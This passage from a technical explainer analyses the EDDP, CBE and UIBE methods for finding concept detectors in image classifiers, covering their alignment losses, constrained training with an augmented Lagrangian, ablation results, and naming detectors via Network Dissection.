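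CBE scored higher than UIBE on all three networks, but the gain on VGG16 was small. The group had tuned the weight of the classifier loss between 0.05 and 0.5 using Broden's labels, and the best value for VGG16 was the minimum, 0.05. ResNet50 had the largest gain in diversity, although the group reused ResNet18's settings for it without further tuning.

The labels of the ResNet50 detectors also shifted from textures to actions, which fits the network's task of recognising actions. The number of detectors that matched an action rose from 140 with UIBE to 1,082 with CBE, while the number that matched a texture fell from 665 to 37. The number of distinct actions rose less, from 73 to 120, so many of the new detectors must share a label.

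### EDDP moves every patch to the boundaries

CBE leaves absent concepts alone, which treats absence as neutral. But a classifier can use absence as evidence, for example by lowering the probability of "beach" when there is no water. EDDP therefore moves a patch to a point where every detector is uncertain, whether or not its concept was present. In the example above, the patch would move to (1, 1), which removes some of the first concept and adds some of the second. Doumanoglou and colleagues call this uncertainty region alignment because it tries to match the region where all detectors are uncertain with the region where the network is uncertain.

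Let the columns of W be the detectors' weight vectors and let b list their thresholds. The vector r = Wᵀx − b then says how far each detector's value lies above its threshold. EDDP needs a shift δ such that Wᵀ(x − δ) = b, which means that

Wᵀδ = r.

If there are fewer detectors than dimensions, many shifts satisfy this equation. The variant called EDDP-U chooses the shortest. Any part of δ perpendicular to all the weight vectors would add length without changing a detector's value, so the shortest shift must be a combination of the weight vectors, δ = Wλ. Substituting this gives WᵀWλ = r and, if the detectors are linearly independent,

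δ = W(WᵀW)⁻¹r = (Wᵀ)⁺r.

The symbol ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse. If no shift satisfies every equation, it gives the one with the smallest total squared error.

The shortest path follows the decoding directions, which generally differ from the directions along which the network writes concepts. The other variant, EDDP-C, allows only combinations of the signal vectors. It sets δ = Ŝv, where the columns of Ŝ are the signal vectors and v lists how much of each to remove. Then WᵀŜv = r, so

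v = (WᵀŜ)⁺r and δ = Ŝ(WᵀŜ)⁺r.

The entry in row i and column j of WᵀŜ is the change in detector i's value when the analyst adds one unit of concept j. If each filter responds only to its own concept, WᵀŜ is the identity matrix and v = r. Otherwise the pseudo-inverse corrects for the overlap between concepts.

In the earlier four-patch example, the sky detector has w = (1, −1) and b = 0.5, the encoding direction is s = (1, 0), and the distractor's direction is (1, 1). A patch at x = (2, 0.5) has w·x = 1.5, so r = 1. The shortest shift is w·r/‖w‖² = (0.5, −0.5), whereas the shift along s is s·r/(w·s) = (1, 0).

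| | Patch | w·x | Signal value | Distractor strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (2, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Shortest path | (1.5, 1.0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Signal path | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both paths remove the same amount of sky, but the shortest path also doubles the distractor.

For both variants, EDDP computes the same entropy loss as CBE on the moved patches:

L_ur = −mean over images of H(f⁺(X′)).

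Before doing so, it applies the layer's activation function, typically a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The upper layers never receive negative features from a ReLU layer, so this keeps the altered map within their usual range of inputs. But it can move a patch off the boundary. For example, the shortest path takes a patch at (0, 0) to (0.25, −0.25). The ReLU changes this to (0.25, 0), where w·x is 0.25 and the detector again marks sky as absent.

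### What a full shift leaves behind

With as many independent detectors as dimensions, W is square and invertible. The shortest path then leads to

x′ = x − (Wᵀ)⁻¹(Wᵀx − b) = (Wᵀ)⁻¹b.

The original patch x cancels out, so every patch of every image moves to the same point, u = (Wᵀ)⁻¹b. If the signal vectors are also independent, the signal path leads to the same point, because Ŝ(WᵀŜ)⁻¹ = (Wᵀ)⁻¹. Suppose the example has a second detector with weights (0, 1) and a threshold of 0.7. The two boundaries cross at (1.2, 0.7), and a full shift moves every patch there. The loss would then measure the network's uncertainty about a single artificial image.

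In practice, EDDP multiplies the shift by a random number κ between 0.1 and 0.5, which Doumanoglou and colleagues found to work better. In the square case this gives

x′ = (1 − κ)x + κu,

so images stay distinct and every patch keeps 50 to 90 percent of its displacement from u. The prediction then only becomes less certain. Suppose ResNet18 scores one class 10 points above each of the other 364, which gives it a probability of 98 percent. If all classes score equally at u, a shift with κ = 0.5 halves the gap and lowers the probability to 29 percent, while κ = 0.1 lowers it only to 96 percent.

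Even with partial shifts, the loss in the square case depends on the detectors only through u. Detectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) with thresholds 1.2 and 0.7 also have boundaries that cross at (1.2, 0.7), so they give the same loss as the pair containing the sky detector. The choice between the two pairs therefore depends on the other losses.

When there are fewer detectors than dimensions, patches still differ after a full shift, but only in dimensions that no detector reads. The shifted images can all give uncertain predictions only if these differences do not affect which class scores highest. The alignment loss therefore favours a set of detectors that together read everything the classifier uses. It does not require each detector to be useful, since adding a detector for a property the classifier does not use would leave the prediction unchanged. CBE's loss is more specific to individual detectors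 because the method determines separately for each one whether to move the patch.

### Does an undecided patch mean an undecided prediction?

EDDP assumes that a network should be uncertain when all the concept information is ambiguous. This is plausible if the classes are equally common and each has its own supporting concepts, because halfway concept values then favour no class. The synthetic data used to test EDDP meet both conditions.

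The assumption is less convincing for real photographs, because a detector scores one patch while the classifier scores the whole image. Suppose sand has a signal value of 2 in sandy patches and 0 elsewhere, and the detector's threshold is 1. Suppose also that the network averages its 49 patches and gives "beach" and "street" equal probability when ten are sandy, which is an average signal value of 20/49, or about 0.41. Moving every patch to the threshold raises the average to 1, the same as if about half the patches were sandy. The network would then rate "beach" as more likely than "street", even though every patch is on the detector's boundary between sand and not sand.

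EDDP moves all concepts at once, so evidence from half-present roads and buildings might cancel the evidence from half-present sand, but exact cancellation isn't guaranteed. Without it, the loss can push a threshold away from the value that best separates patches with the concept from those without it.

One measurement gives the assumption limited support. For a photograph of a baseball field, ResNet18 gave the correct class a score of 19.7. After a full shift along the signal vectors, followed by the ReLU, the score fell to 0.0003. This suggests that the shift removed the evidence for that class, but the prediction is uncertain only if the other 364 classes have similar scores. A better test would measure the entropy on new images after a full shift and compare it with the entropy after equally long shifts in random directions.

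The first table's comparison of CBE's shift with EDDP's also gives mixed support. EDDP's shift improved three of the four scores, but two of the improvements were on ResNet50 and the third was only 2 percent. It lowered the fourth score, total IoU on ResNet18, by 3 percent. Moving absent concepts as well as present ones seems to help some networks and make little difference to others.

### Effects on the detectors

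Doumanoglou and colleagues also trained EDDP with and without an alignment loss, using seven detectors for every eight dimensions. Each cell below gives the result without an alignment loss, followed by the results for EDDP-U and EDDP-C.

| Network | Precision | Diversity | Total IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.83 / 0.83 / 0.82 | 29.0 / 32.1 / 31.3 | 47.1 / 47.5 / 46.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.74 / 0.76 / 0.74 | 16.0 / 16.5 / 16.4 | 28.7 / 31.4 / 28.6 |
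| ResNet50 | 0.75 / 0.78 / 0.76 | 30.8 / 34.2 / 36.7 | 157.5 / 162.9 / 113.9 |

Both variants raised diversity on all three networks. EDDP-U raised it by about 10 percent on ResNet18 and ResNet50, but its other gains were small. With perpendicular detectors, the shortest-path loss raised diversity from 14.4 to 16.4 on EfficientNet and from 29.4 to 33.0 on ResNet50, but lowered it slightly on ResNet18.

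EDDP-C differs from EDDP-U in more than its path. It starts from EDDP-U's detectors, computes their signal vectors, and then trains both together for half as many passes again as the main stage. It also adds the filter-signal orthogonality loss, which EDDP-U doesn't use. EDDP-U computes its signal vectors only after training.

### Which change makes directions influential?

EDDP-C finds many more directions with a statistically significant influence on at least one class than EDDP-U does. On EfficientNet, it finds 673, compared with 107 for EDDP-U. The significance test, which a later section explains, compares each signal vector with vectors learned from shuffled labels.

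An ablation in the paper's appendix separates the effect of the path from that of the orthogonality loss. Each cell below gives the number of influential directions, followed by the number of direction-class pairs in which the direction influences the class.

| Training | ResNet18 (448 directions) | EfficientNet-B0 (1,120) | ResNet50 (1,792) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment loss | 291 / 2,104 | 93 / 216 | 370 / 548 |
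| Shortest path (EDDP-U) | 264 / 1,565 | 107 / 243 | 393 / 570 |
| Signal path | 322 / 2,285 | 426 / 714 | 1,154 / 2,250 |
| Shortest path and orthogonality | 296 / 1,786 | 668 / 1,445 | 1,676 / 7,946 |
| Signal path and orthogonality (EDDP-C) | 296 / 1,892 | 673 / 1,484 | 1,353 / 3,913 |

The signal path increases influence when nothing else in the losses changes, raising the number of directions from 107 to 426 on EfficientNet and from 393 to 1,154 on ResNet50. Adding the orthogonality loss to the shortest path instead raises the number more, to 668 and 1,676. Once that loss is in place, switching to the signal path adds only 5 directions on EfficientNet and removes 323 on ResNet50. The increase from 107 to 673 on EfficientNet is therefore poor evidence for the signal path specifically.

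The extra training stage is another possible cause. All three variants in the bottom rows need signal vectors during training, so they also differ from EDDP-U in having this extra stage. Continuing to train EDDP-U for the same number of passes, without the signal path or the orthogonality loss, would show how much the additional training contributes.

On ResNet18, the choice of losses matters much less. The signal path alone gives the largest number of influential directions, 322, while training without any alignment loss gives 291, more than EDDP-U's 264. The paper's main text reports 304 directions and 1,692 pairs for EDDP-C on this network, but the appendix reports 296 and 1,892, so differences of this size deserve little weight.

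The shortest-path loss alone hardly changes the number of influential directions on any of the three networks. This fits the argument that it constrains the information the detectors extract together, while the other losses determine the individual directions. EDDP-U may help to find a wider range of concepts, but directions that the network doesn't use remain a problem.

Even the large increases need careful interpretation, because the number of significant directions doesn't show how strongly the network depends on them. Doumanoglou and colleagues also averaged the network's sensitivity over all directions and classes, on a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects how consistently a step along a direction raises or lowers a class's probability. This average is 0.94 on EfficientNet for both EDDP-U and EDDP-C, and it falls from 0.85 to 0.84 on ResNet50. With averages this close to the maximum, small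 changes in sensitivity might move many directions past the significance cut-off.

On ResNet50, adding the orthogonality loss to the shortest path also cuts total IoU from 162.9 to 109.4, while using the signal path without it gives 164.8. Diversity is higher for the shortest path with orthogonality (36.5) than for the signal path alone (30.6). For this network, the orthogonality loss seems to explain why EDDP-C finds a wider range of concepts but outlines them less well.

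## Balancing the terms of the training objective

EDDP's full objective has seven loss terms, and a change to the detectors that lowers one term often raises another. The balance between the terms determines how long the weight vectors grow, how many patches each detector detects, and whether some detectors stop working. UIBE and CBE use a fixed weighted sum of their terms, while EDDP sets an upper limit on most of its terms.

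### Where the terms conflict

In EDDP, a detector's margin M_i is 1 divided by the length of its weight vector w_i. The maximum margin loss is the average of 1/M_i, so it equals the average length of the weight vectors. The sigmoid's input is a patch's distance from the detector's boundary multiplied by the length of w_i, so a longer vector makes every output more confident even if the boundary doesn't move.

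Suppose a patch lies 0.5 inside the boundary of one detector and 0.5 outside the boundaries of two others.

| Length of each weight vector | Outputs | Sparsity loss | Maximum activation loss | Maximum margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.62, 0.38, 0.38) | 1.54 | 1.08 | 1 |
| 5 | (0.92, 0.08, 0.08) | 0.73 | 0.62 | 5 |
| 10 | (0.99, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.12 | 0.11 | 10 |

Without the margin loss, training could keep lowering the other two losses by lengthening the vectors. If the margin loss were the only term, the vectors would shrink to zero and every output would be 0.5. A moderate weight on the margin loss makes detectors gain confidence by moving their boundaries rather than lengthening their vectors. For example, if this patch were 1 unit from each boundary instead of 0.5, vectors of length 5 would give the outputs in the last row.

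The conflict with sparsity gets worse as the number of detectors grows. In the earlier example with 448 detectors, a patch had to lie 8.4 margins below the other thresholds, a distance of 1.7 if the vectors have length 5 or 2.1 if they have length 4. The minimum group size also works against sparsity, since a detector that never fires adds nothing to any patch's entropy.

### Fixed weights

CBE minimises a weighted sum of its five losses:

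L = λ_s L_s + λ_ma L_ma + λ_ic L_ic + λ_mm L_mm + λ_cc L_cc.

Doumanoglou and colleagues chose the weights with an automatic search that trained detectors on part of Broden and scored their diversity on another part. The search was limited to 180 trials for ResNet18 and 120 for VGG16.

| Loss | Range searched | Best for ResNet18 | Best for VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | 1 to 10 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
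| Maximum activation | 1 to 10 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Inactive classifier | 1 to 10 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Maximum margin | 0.1 to 10 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Classifier | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Scoring diversity requires labels, so an analyst without them can't repeat this search. The group offered these values as starting points for such cases, but the best activation weight for VGG16 is more than twice that for ResNet18, and its best classifier weight is a fifth of ResNet18's.

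Weights are hard to transfer because they set an exchange rate between losses and leave the final values open. Suppose every patch of a concept lies at distance d from the boundary, and training chooses the length n of the weight vector by minimising

−ln σ(dn) + 0.1n.

At the minimum, one more unit of length would lower the first term by 0.1, which is exactly what it costs. The resulting length and output depend on d:

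| Distance d | Length n | Output σ(dn) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.95 |

An analyst who wants outputs of about 0.9 would have to know d in advance or train repeatedly with different weights.

Minimising a weighted sum of losses also cannot select some compromises, whatever the weights. Suppose training can end in one of three states, with losses (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). With positive weights a and b, the weighted sums are b, 0.6(a + b) and a. The middle sum is never the smallest, because the smaller of a and b is at most half of a + b. Minimising the second loss while requiring the first to be at most 0.6 selects the middle state.

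### Limits in place of weights

Doumanoglou and colleagues give the conflicts between terms, and the work of tuning weights for each network and dataset, as their reasons for changing the formulation in EDDP. They minimise

λ_fs L_fs + λ_ur L_ur

subject to L_ma ≤ τ_ma, L_ic ≤ τ_ic, L_mm ≤ τ_mm, L_eac ≤ τ_eac and L_fso ≤ τ_fso.

Each τ is the target maximum for its loss. Only focal sparsity and uncertainty region alignment are still optimized without a target. The last constraint applies only to EDDP-C.

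Setting targets for the constrained terms suits their purpose, which is mostly to rule out bad solutions. Once every group has enough patches, there is no reason to give up sparsity for larger groups. The analyst still has to choose the targets, but can state them as properties of the detectors, such as the maximum acceptable average length of their weight vectors.

### How the augmented Lagrangian works

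Gradient descent doesn't handle constraints by itself. EDDP uses the augmented Lagrangian, a method from 1969 that turns the constrained problem into a series of unconstrained ones. Let F be the quantity to minimise and g_j = L_j − τ_j the amount by which loss j exceeds its target. Each constraint gets a multiplier m_j, which starts at 0, and all of them share a penalty strength c. The standard form for inequality constraints is

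A = F + Σ_j (1/(2c)) [ max(0, m_j + c g_j)² − m_j² ].

The analyst minimises A with the multipliers held fixed, then updates each one,

m_j ← max(0, m_j + c g_j),

and repeats. The gradient of A is

∇A = ∇F + Σ_j max(0, m_j + c g_j) ∇L_j,

so max(0, m_j + c g_j) acts as the weight on loss j. This weight rises as long as the loss stays above its target and falls when the loss drops below it. The procedure therefore searches for suitable weights during a single training run.

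For example, suppose we want to minimise (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1, with c = 2. In the first round m is 0, and setting the derivative to zero gives 2(x − 2) + 2(x − 1) = 0, so x = 1.5. This exceeds the limit by 0.5, so m becomes 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1. In the second round, we solve 2(x − 2) + 1 + 2(x − 1) = 0.

| Round | Multiplier before | x | Excess over the limit | Multiplier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
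| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.125 | 1.75 |
| Limit | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The excess halves in every round and falls below 0.01 in the seventh. Without a multiplier, the penalty strength would have to be about 198 to reduce the excess to 0.01, and gradient descent has to take tiny steps when the penalty is that steep. If the constraint were x ≤ 3, the solution x = 2 would already satisfy it, and the multiplier would stay at 0.

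A neural network's losses can't be solved exactly in each round, so in practice the multipliers change after a set number of gradient steps. Doumanoglou and colleagues do not give their penalty strength or update schedule in the paper, so anyone reproducing the results has to take these from the released code or choose their own.

### The published settings

The weights on the two remaining goals are 2.6 for focal sparsity and 0.25 for alignment in all of the EDDP experiments. The targets vary:

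| Target | Synthetic data, first stage | Synthetic data, last stage | Chess pieces | Large classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum activation | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Maximum margin | 5 | 15 | 8 | 5 or 6 |
| Inactive classifier | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Excessively active classifier | not used | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Filter-signal orthogonality | not used | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The two weights equal the values that CBE's search found for sparsity and the classifier loss on ResNet18. EDDP's settings therefore depend indirectly on Broden's labels, although its training does not use them. If both entropies are in bits, a 0.1-bit increase in the entropy of the patch assignments raises the training loss about as much as a 1-bit decrease in the entropy of the predictions.

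An activation target of 0.8 is lenient. If a single detector responds to a patch with output y, the patch's loss is −log₂ y, which is 0.8 for an output of 0.57. The target also applies only to the average over patches. If nine patches in ten had a loss of 0.3, the tenth could have a loss of 5.3, or an output of about 0.03. The constraint therefore allows a minority of patches to have no detector.

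The margin target caps the average length of the weight vectors, at 5 for ResNet18, EfficientNet-B0 and VGG16 and at 6 for Inception-v3 and ResNet50. With a weight vector of length 5, a patch must lie 0.44 from the boundary to get an output of 0.9, and 0.92 from it to get an output of 0.99.

The synthetic data needed a looser cap on the weight vector's length because the signal values for present and absent concepts are close together. The highest absent value is 2.25 and the lowest present value is 2.75, so a threshold of 2.5 is only 0.25 from each. At that distance, an output of 0.9 requires a length of at least 8.8, and a length of 5 gives at most 0.78.

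The same cap can also be stricter or looser depending on the network. EDDP standardises the detectors' values only in the first stage of training. After that, distances are in the units of the raw features, so a cap of 5 would be ten times looser for a network whose features were ten times larger. For a new network, it makes sense to compare the cap with the spread of w·x over patches, where w has length 1.

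A target of 0 for the two group-size losses means that every detector's group must stay within its limits. Neither loss can fall below 0, so their multipliers can rise but never fall. High multipliers have no effect while all groups are within the limits, because both losses then have zero gradient. But if groups often leave the limits early in training, the penalty for leaving them later can become very steep.

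The orthogonality target of 0.01 is the strictest. The loss is roughly the typical cosine between a filter and another concept's signal vector, and even random vectors in 512 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.044. Doumanoglou and colleagues report that the loss settles near 0.02, about twice the target, when they train with the orthogonality term, compared with about 0.1 for directions trained without it.

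If this kept the multiplier growing, the orthogonality term may have gained more weight than the group intended. That could help explain why adding it cut total IoU so much on ResNet50. A run with a target of 0.03 would be a simple check.

### The four training stages

EDDP does not apply all the terms from the start. Doumanoglou and colleagues train in four stages:

1. Train perpendicular, standardised detectors as in CBE, with the shortest-path alignment loss in place of CBE's classifier loss.
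2. Drop both restrictions, replace the sparsity loss with focal sparsity, add the excessively active classifier loss, and continue training.
3. Compute each detector's signal vector.
4. Train the detectors and signal vectors together, with the signal-path alignment loss and the orthogonality loss.

EDDP-U takes its detectors from the second stage, while EDDP-C continues to the fourth. Starting with the simpler problem makes sense because signal vectors are only meaningful once the detectors find something consistent. During the fourth stage, the method uses running averages over batches to estimate the covariances and variances used to compute the signal vectors. These averages lag slightly behind the changing filters, which is a good reason to take small steps.

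The table gives the number of passes through the images and the learning rate for each stage that uses gradient descent, along with the maximum time per stage.

| Network | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 4 | Time per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 500, 0.005 | 2,500, 0.00025 | 1,250, 0.00005 | 2 hours |
| VGG16 | 1,000, 0.001 | 1,000, 0.0001 | 500, 0.0001 | 1 hour |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 800, 0.001 | 3,500, 0.00005 | 1,750, 0.00005 | 5 hours |
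| ResNet50 | 1,300, 0.001 | 2,600, 0.00025 | 1,300, 0.0001 | 10 hours |
| Inception-v3 | 1,500, 0.001 | 3,000, 0.00005 | 1,500, 0.00005 | 13 hours |

One of the three Inception-v3 runs, with 1,792 detectors, used a learning rate of 0.01 in the first stage. ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 each ran on one GPU, and the other networks each ran on four. The learning rates are for batches of 4,096 images. When the group changed the batch size to fit the available memory, they scaled the learning rate with it.

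All stages use Adam with cosine annealing, which lowers the learning rate smoothly towards zero. This can interfere with the constraints, because a multiplier that is still rising near the end of a stage has little effect when the steps are too small to bring the loss down to its target. This may also be why the orthogonality loss stops at 0.02.

### How much the margin target matters

Doumanoglou and colleagues varied one target, the cap on the average length of the weight vectors. Each cell gives the results for caps of 4, 5 and 6.

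| Network and variant | Diversity | Total IoU | Detectors firing per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0, EDDP-U | 23.0 / 16.5 / 16.1 | 37.5 / 31.4 / 30.5 | 1.54 / 1.61 / 1.60 |
| EfficientNet-B0, EDDP-C | 22.3 / 16.4 / 16.2 | 34.9 / 28.6 / 28.2 | 1.52 / 1.54 / 1.57 |
| ResNet18, EDDP-U | 32.3 / 32.1 / 32.4 | 45.9 / 47.5 / 48.8 | 1.27 / 1.32 / 1.32 |
| ResNet18, EDDP-C | 31.7 / 31.3 / 31.0 | 44.7 / 46.3 / 46.0 | 1.27 / 1.33 / 1.31 |

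On EfficientNet, lowering the cap from 5 to 4 raised EDDP-U's diversity by 39 percent, while lowering it from 6 to 5 made almost no difference. The group did not try a cap of 3, so the best value may be below 4. On ResNet18, diversity hardly changed and total IoU fell slightly with the tightest cap.

Slightly fewer detectors fired per patch with a cap of 4 than with a cap of 5, so the feared conflict with sparsity didn't appear in this range. But this count excludes weak outputs, so the sparsity loss may still have risen.

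The earlier comparisons used a single cap for each network, so a small difference between two versions of the objective could come from one of them being closer to its own best cap. On EfficientNet, adding the shortest-path alignment loss raised diversity by 0.5, while changing the cap raised it by 6.5. The EfficientNet result also weakens the case that targets are easy to set, because the group needed Broden's labels to find that a cap of 4 was better than 5 and could not have learned this from the unlabelled losses.

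### Does the Lagrangian produce better detectors?

No published experiment changes only how the terms are combined. Doumanoglou and colleagues write that the Lagrangian greatly stabilised training on the synthetic data and avoided local optima, but they don't report a weighted-sum run for comparison. The closest evidence comes from perpendicular detectors, which they trained with a weighted sum in one experiment and with the Lagrangian in another. Each cell gives the number of detectors, their total IoU and their diversity.

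| Network and classifier term | Weighted sum | Augmented Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, none | 512, 60.9, 28.4 | 448, 54.3, 26.4 |
| ResNet18, shortest path | 512, 67.3, 32.2 | 448, 54.6, 26.1 |
| ResNet50, none | 2,048, 124.7, 18.5 | 1,792, 121.7, 29.4 |
| ResNet50, shortest path | 2,048, 158.8, 33.0 | 1,792, 137.8, 33.0 |

On ResNet18, the weighted sum did better in both rows. It had 14 percent more detectors, which accounts for the gap in total IoU in the first row but only about 60 percent of it in the second. On ResNet50 without a classifier term, the Lagrangian reached much higher diversity with fewer detectors. This fits the argument for targets, since the group had tuned the weights on ResNet18 and reused them on ResNet50. But the advantage in diversity disappears in the last row. The runs also differ in length, since CBE trains for at most 300 passes, while the first stage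 of EDDP on ResNet50 lasts 1,300.

The Lagrangian therefore seems convenient for networks whose loss weights have not been tuned, but there is little evidence that it improves on well-tuned weights.

### Other ways to balance losses

Research on multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, has produced many methods for adjusting weights during training. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, learn a noise level v_k for each task. In its simplest form, the objective is

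Σ_k [ L_k/(2v_k) + ½ log v_k ].

The best v_k for a given loss is L_k, so each loss gets a weight of 1/(2L_k). This doesn't work for EDDP's terms as they stand. The group-size losses can reach zero, where the weight becomes infinite, and the alignment loss is negative, so the objective has no minimum.

*GradNorm* (Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues, 2018) adjusts the loss weights so that the tasks' gradients have similar sizes, with larger gradients for tasks that are learning slowly. When group sizes are within their limits, the group-size loss has no gradient, whatever its weight.

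Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) change the gradients directly in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. When two gradients conflict, their method removes from each one the component that opposes the other. For example, the gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 1) become (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). If the length of a weight vector were the only parameter, the gradients of the activation and margin losses would point in exactly opposite directions. The method would then cancel both and leave the length unchanged.

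*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma et al., 2022) found that adding the losses with equal weights performed as well as specialised multi-task methods, provided that the network also had standard regularisation. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani et al., 2022) found that such methods gave no gain over a weighted sum of the losses with well-tuned weights.

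These findings are evidence against adding a complicated weighting scheme to UIBE or CBE. They are less informative about EDDP's choice, because in multi-task learning the analyst can tune weights by measuring performance on labelled data, which someone looking for concepts without labels cannot do.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue for constraints in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Penalties in Deep Learning*. They point out that when a problem has real requirements, a fixed penalty may need extensive tuning, and no penalty weight may both satisfy the requirements and give the best performance. The earlier example with three possible end states has this problem. The argument applies well to group sizes, because the analyst can state a requirement in advance, but less well to the margin, because the value of 5 was a guess.

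### Diagnosing failed runs

The total loss is a poor measure of progress because the weights on its terms change during training. Recording each term's value, target and current weight, max(0, m_j + c g_j), is more useful.

When the targets cannot all be met, some losses level off above their targets while their multipliers keep growing. For instance, adding the constraint x ≥ 1.5 to the earlier example makes the two limits incompatible. With the same penalty strength, x settles at 1.25, halfway between the limits, and each multiplier eventually grows by 0.5 every round. The remedy is to loosen one of the targets whose multipliers are growing.

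Simple arithmetic can identify some infeasible combinations before training. If six detectors can each cover at most 10 percent of the patches, together they can cover at most 60 percent. If the highest output on each remaining patch is 0.01, those patches alone add at least 0.4 × 6.6, or about 2.7, to the average activation loss, far above a target of 0.8.

In oscillation, a loss instead swings above and below its target, and its multiplier follows with a delay. This happens when the multiplier changes too quickly for the detectors to keep up. If x and m in the example both change in small steps at the same time, then without the quadratic penalty they start to oscillate when the multiplier's learning rate is higher than that of x. With a penalty strength c of 2, they start to oscillate only when it is more than 4 times that of x. Slower multiplier updates or a somewhat larger c should therefore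 help. In *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) also propose making the update respond to changes in the violation as well as to its size.

Noise can cause a similar problem for group sizes. The number of patches assigned to a detector varies from batch to batch, so a detector whose average group size equals the minimum would fall below it in roughly half of the batches. With a target of 0, each shortfall raises the multiplier and nothing lowers it. Updating the multipliers from averages over the whole dataset avoids most of this problem, as does setting the target slightly above 0, such as the 0.01 used in the chess experiment.

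Collapsed detectors are easy to miss because most of the constraints apply to averages. If 48 of 448 weight vectors shrink to almost zero, the other 400 can have an average length of 5.6 without breaking a cap of 5 on the overall average. The 48 short vectors give nearly the same output for every patch, so they detect nothing.

The analyst should check each detector's vector length, the share of patches on which its output exceeds 0.5, and its highest output. A detector that never exceeds 0.5 is dead, even if it meets the minimum group size. Two detectors that fire on nearly the same patches are duplicates. The analyst can discard a few dead or duplicate detectors after training. If there are many, the set probably has too many detectors, or the minimum group size is too low for the batch size.

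## Naming the detectors and comparing them with other methods

Training without labels produces detectors that have numbers but no names, so the analyst has to work out what each one responds to. The EDDP experiments use Broden's labels to name the detectors and to score them, so any gap in the labels affects both the names and the scores.

### Network Dissection step by step

Bau and colleagues developed Network Dissection to name single units, but the procedure works for any set of directions:

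1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
2. Find the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled outlines and mark the pixels above that value.
4. For every concept, compute the dataset-wide IoU between marked and labelled pixels.
5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, and count it as a detector if that IoU passes the 0.04 cut-off.

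EDDP's detectors have their own thresholds, so they don't need step 2. Doumanoglou and colleagues also choose each detector's name using one part of Broden and compute its IoU on another, because with 1,197 concepts to choose from, the best match on a single set of images would partly reflect luck.

Step 4 uses only images with at least one label in the concept's category. Without this rule, a "striped" detector would get a lower IoU for marking a striped shirt in a photograph where nobody labelled textures. But Broden's texture labels all come from one collection of texture photographs, so a detector named "striped" could fire throughout photographs of kitchens and streets without affecting its IoU.

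Bau's group checked the names with human raters. The raters saw 15 images with a unit's most strongly activating regions highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of those regions. In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, 194 of 256 units had a human-written description that raters agreed with. For those units, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic names, compared with 91 percent of the human-written ones in a second round. In the first layer, they accepted only 37 percent of the automatic names. An automatic name is a good first guess, but the analyst should still look at the highlighted regions.

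### When the right label is missing

Suppose a detector finds one breed of dog perfectly, and the dataset labels only "dog". If that breed makes up 10 percent of the dog pixels, the detector gets the name "dog" with a precision of 1 and a recall and IoU of 0.10. If the breed makes up 3 percent, the IoU is 0.03 and the detector counts as uninterpretable, even though its precision is still 1.

A concept with no suitable label can also get a misleading name. For example, a detector for lens flare might overlap enough with "sky" to pass the cut-off and be named "sky".

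This problem may be common in EfficientNet-B0, where only 225 of EDDP-U's 1,120 detectors (20 percent) pass the cut-off. Doumanoglou and colleagues show examples of failed detectors, and many of these each respond to a single recognisable thing. However, 64 percent of the detectors pass on Inception-v3, which was trained on the same ImageNet classes, so missing labels probably aren't the full explanation.

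### Scores for a whole set of detectors

Coverage is the share of patches on which at least one detector fires. Redundancy is the average number of detectors that fire per patch. If 0, 1, 1 and 3 detectors fire on four patches, coverage is 0.75 and redundancy is 1.25. Lower thresholds raise both, so high coverage is impressive only if redundancy is low.

Precision, recall and F1 measure how well each detector matches its assigned label, and the reported values are averages over detectors. Average precision (AP) doesn't depend on the threshold.

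The total IoU and diversity scores from earlier sections also have the names S1 and S2. Doumanoglou and colleagues introduced them with UIBE to avoid relying on one cut-off. If φ_i is the IoU of detector i with its assigned concept, and ξ is a cut-off between 0 and 1, then

S1 = ∫ (number of detectors with φ_i ≥ ξ) dξ = Σ_i φ_i

S2 = ∫ (number of distinct concepts among those detectors) dξ = Σ_c max φ_i,

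where the maximum is over the detectors named after concept c. A detector with an IoU of 0.3 counts at every cut-off up to 0.3, so it adds 0.3 to S1. Suppose four detectors have the names and scores "sky" 0.30, "sky" 0.10, "car" 0.20 and "tree" 0.05. Then S1 is 0.65 and S2 is 0.55, because the second sky detector adds nothing to S2. S1 equals the number of detectors times their average IoU, so it favours large sets and gives full credit for duplicates.

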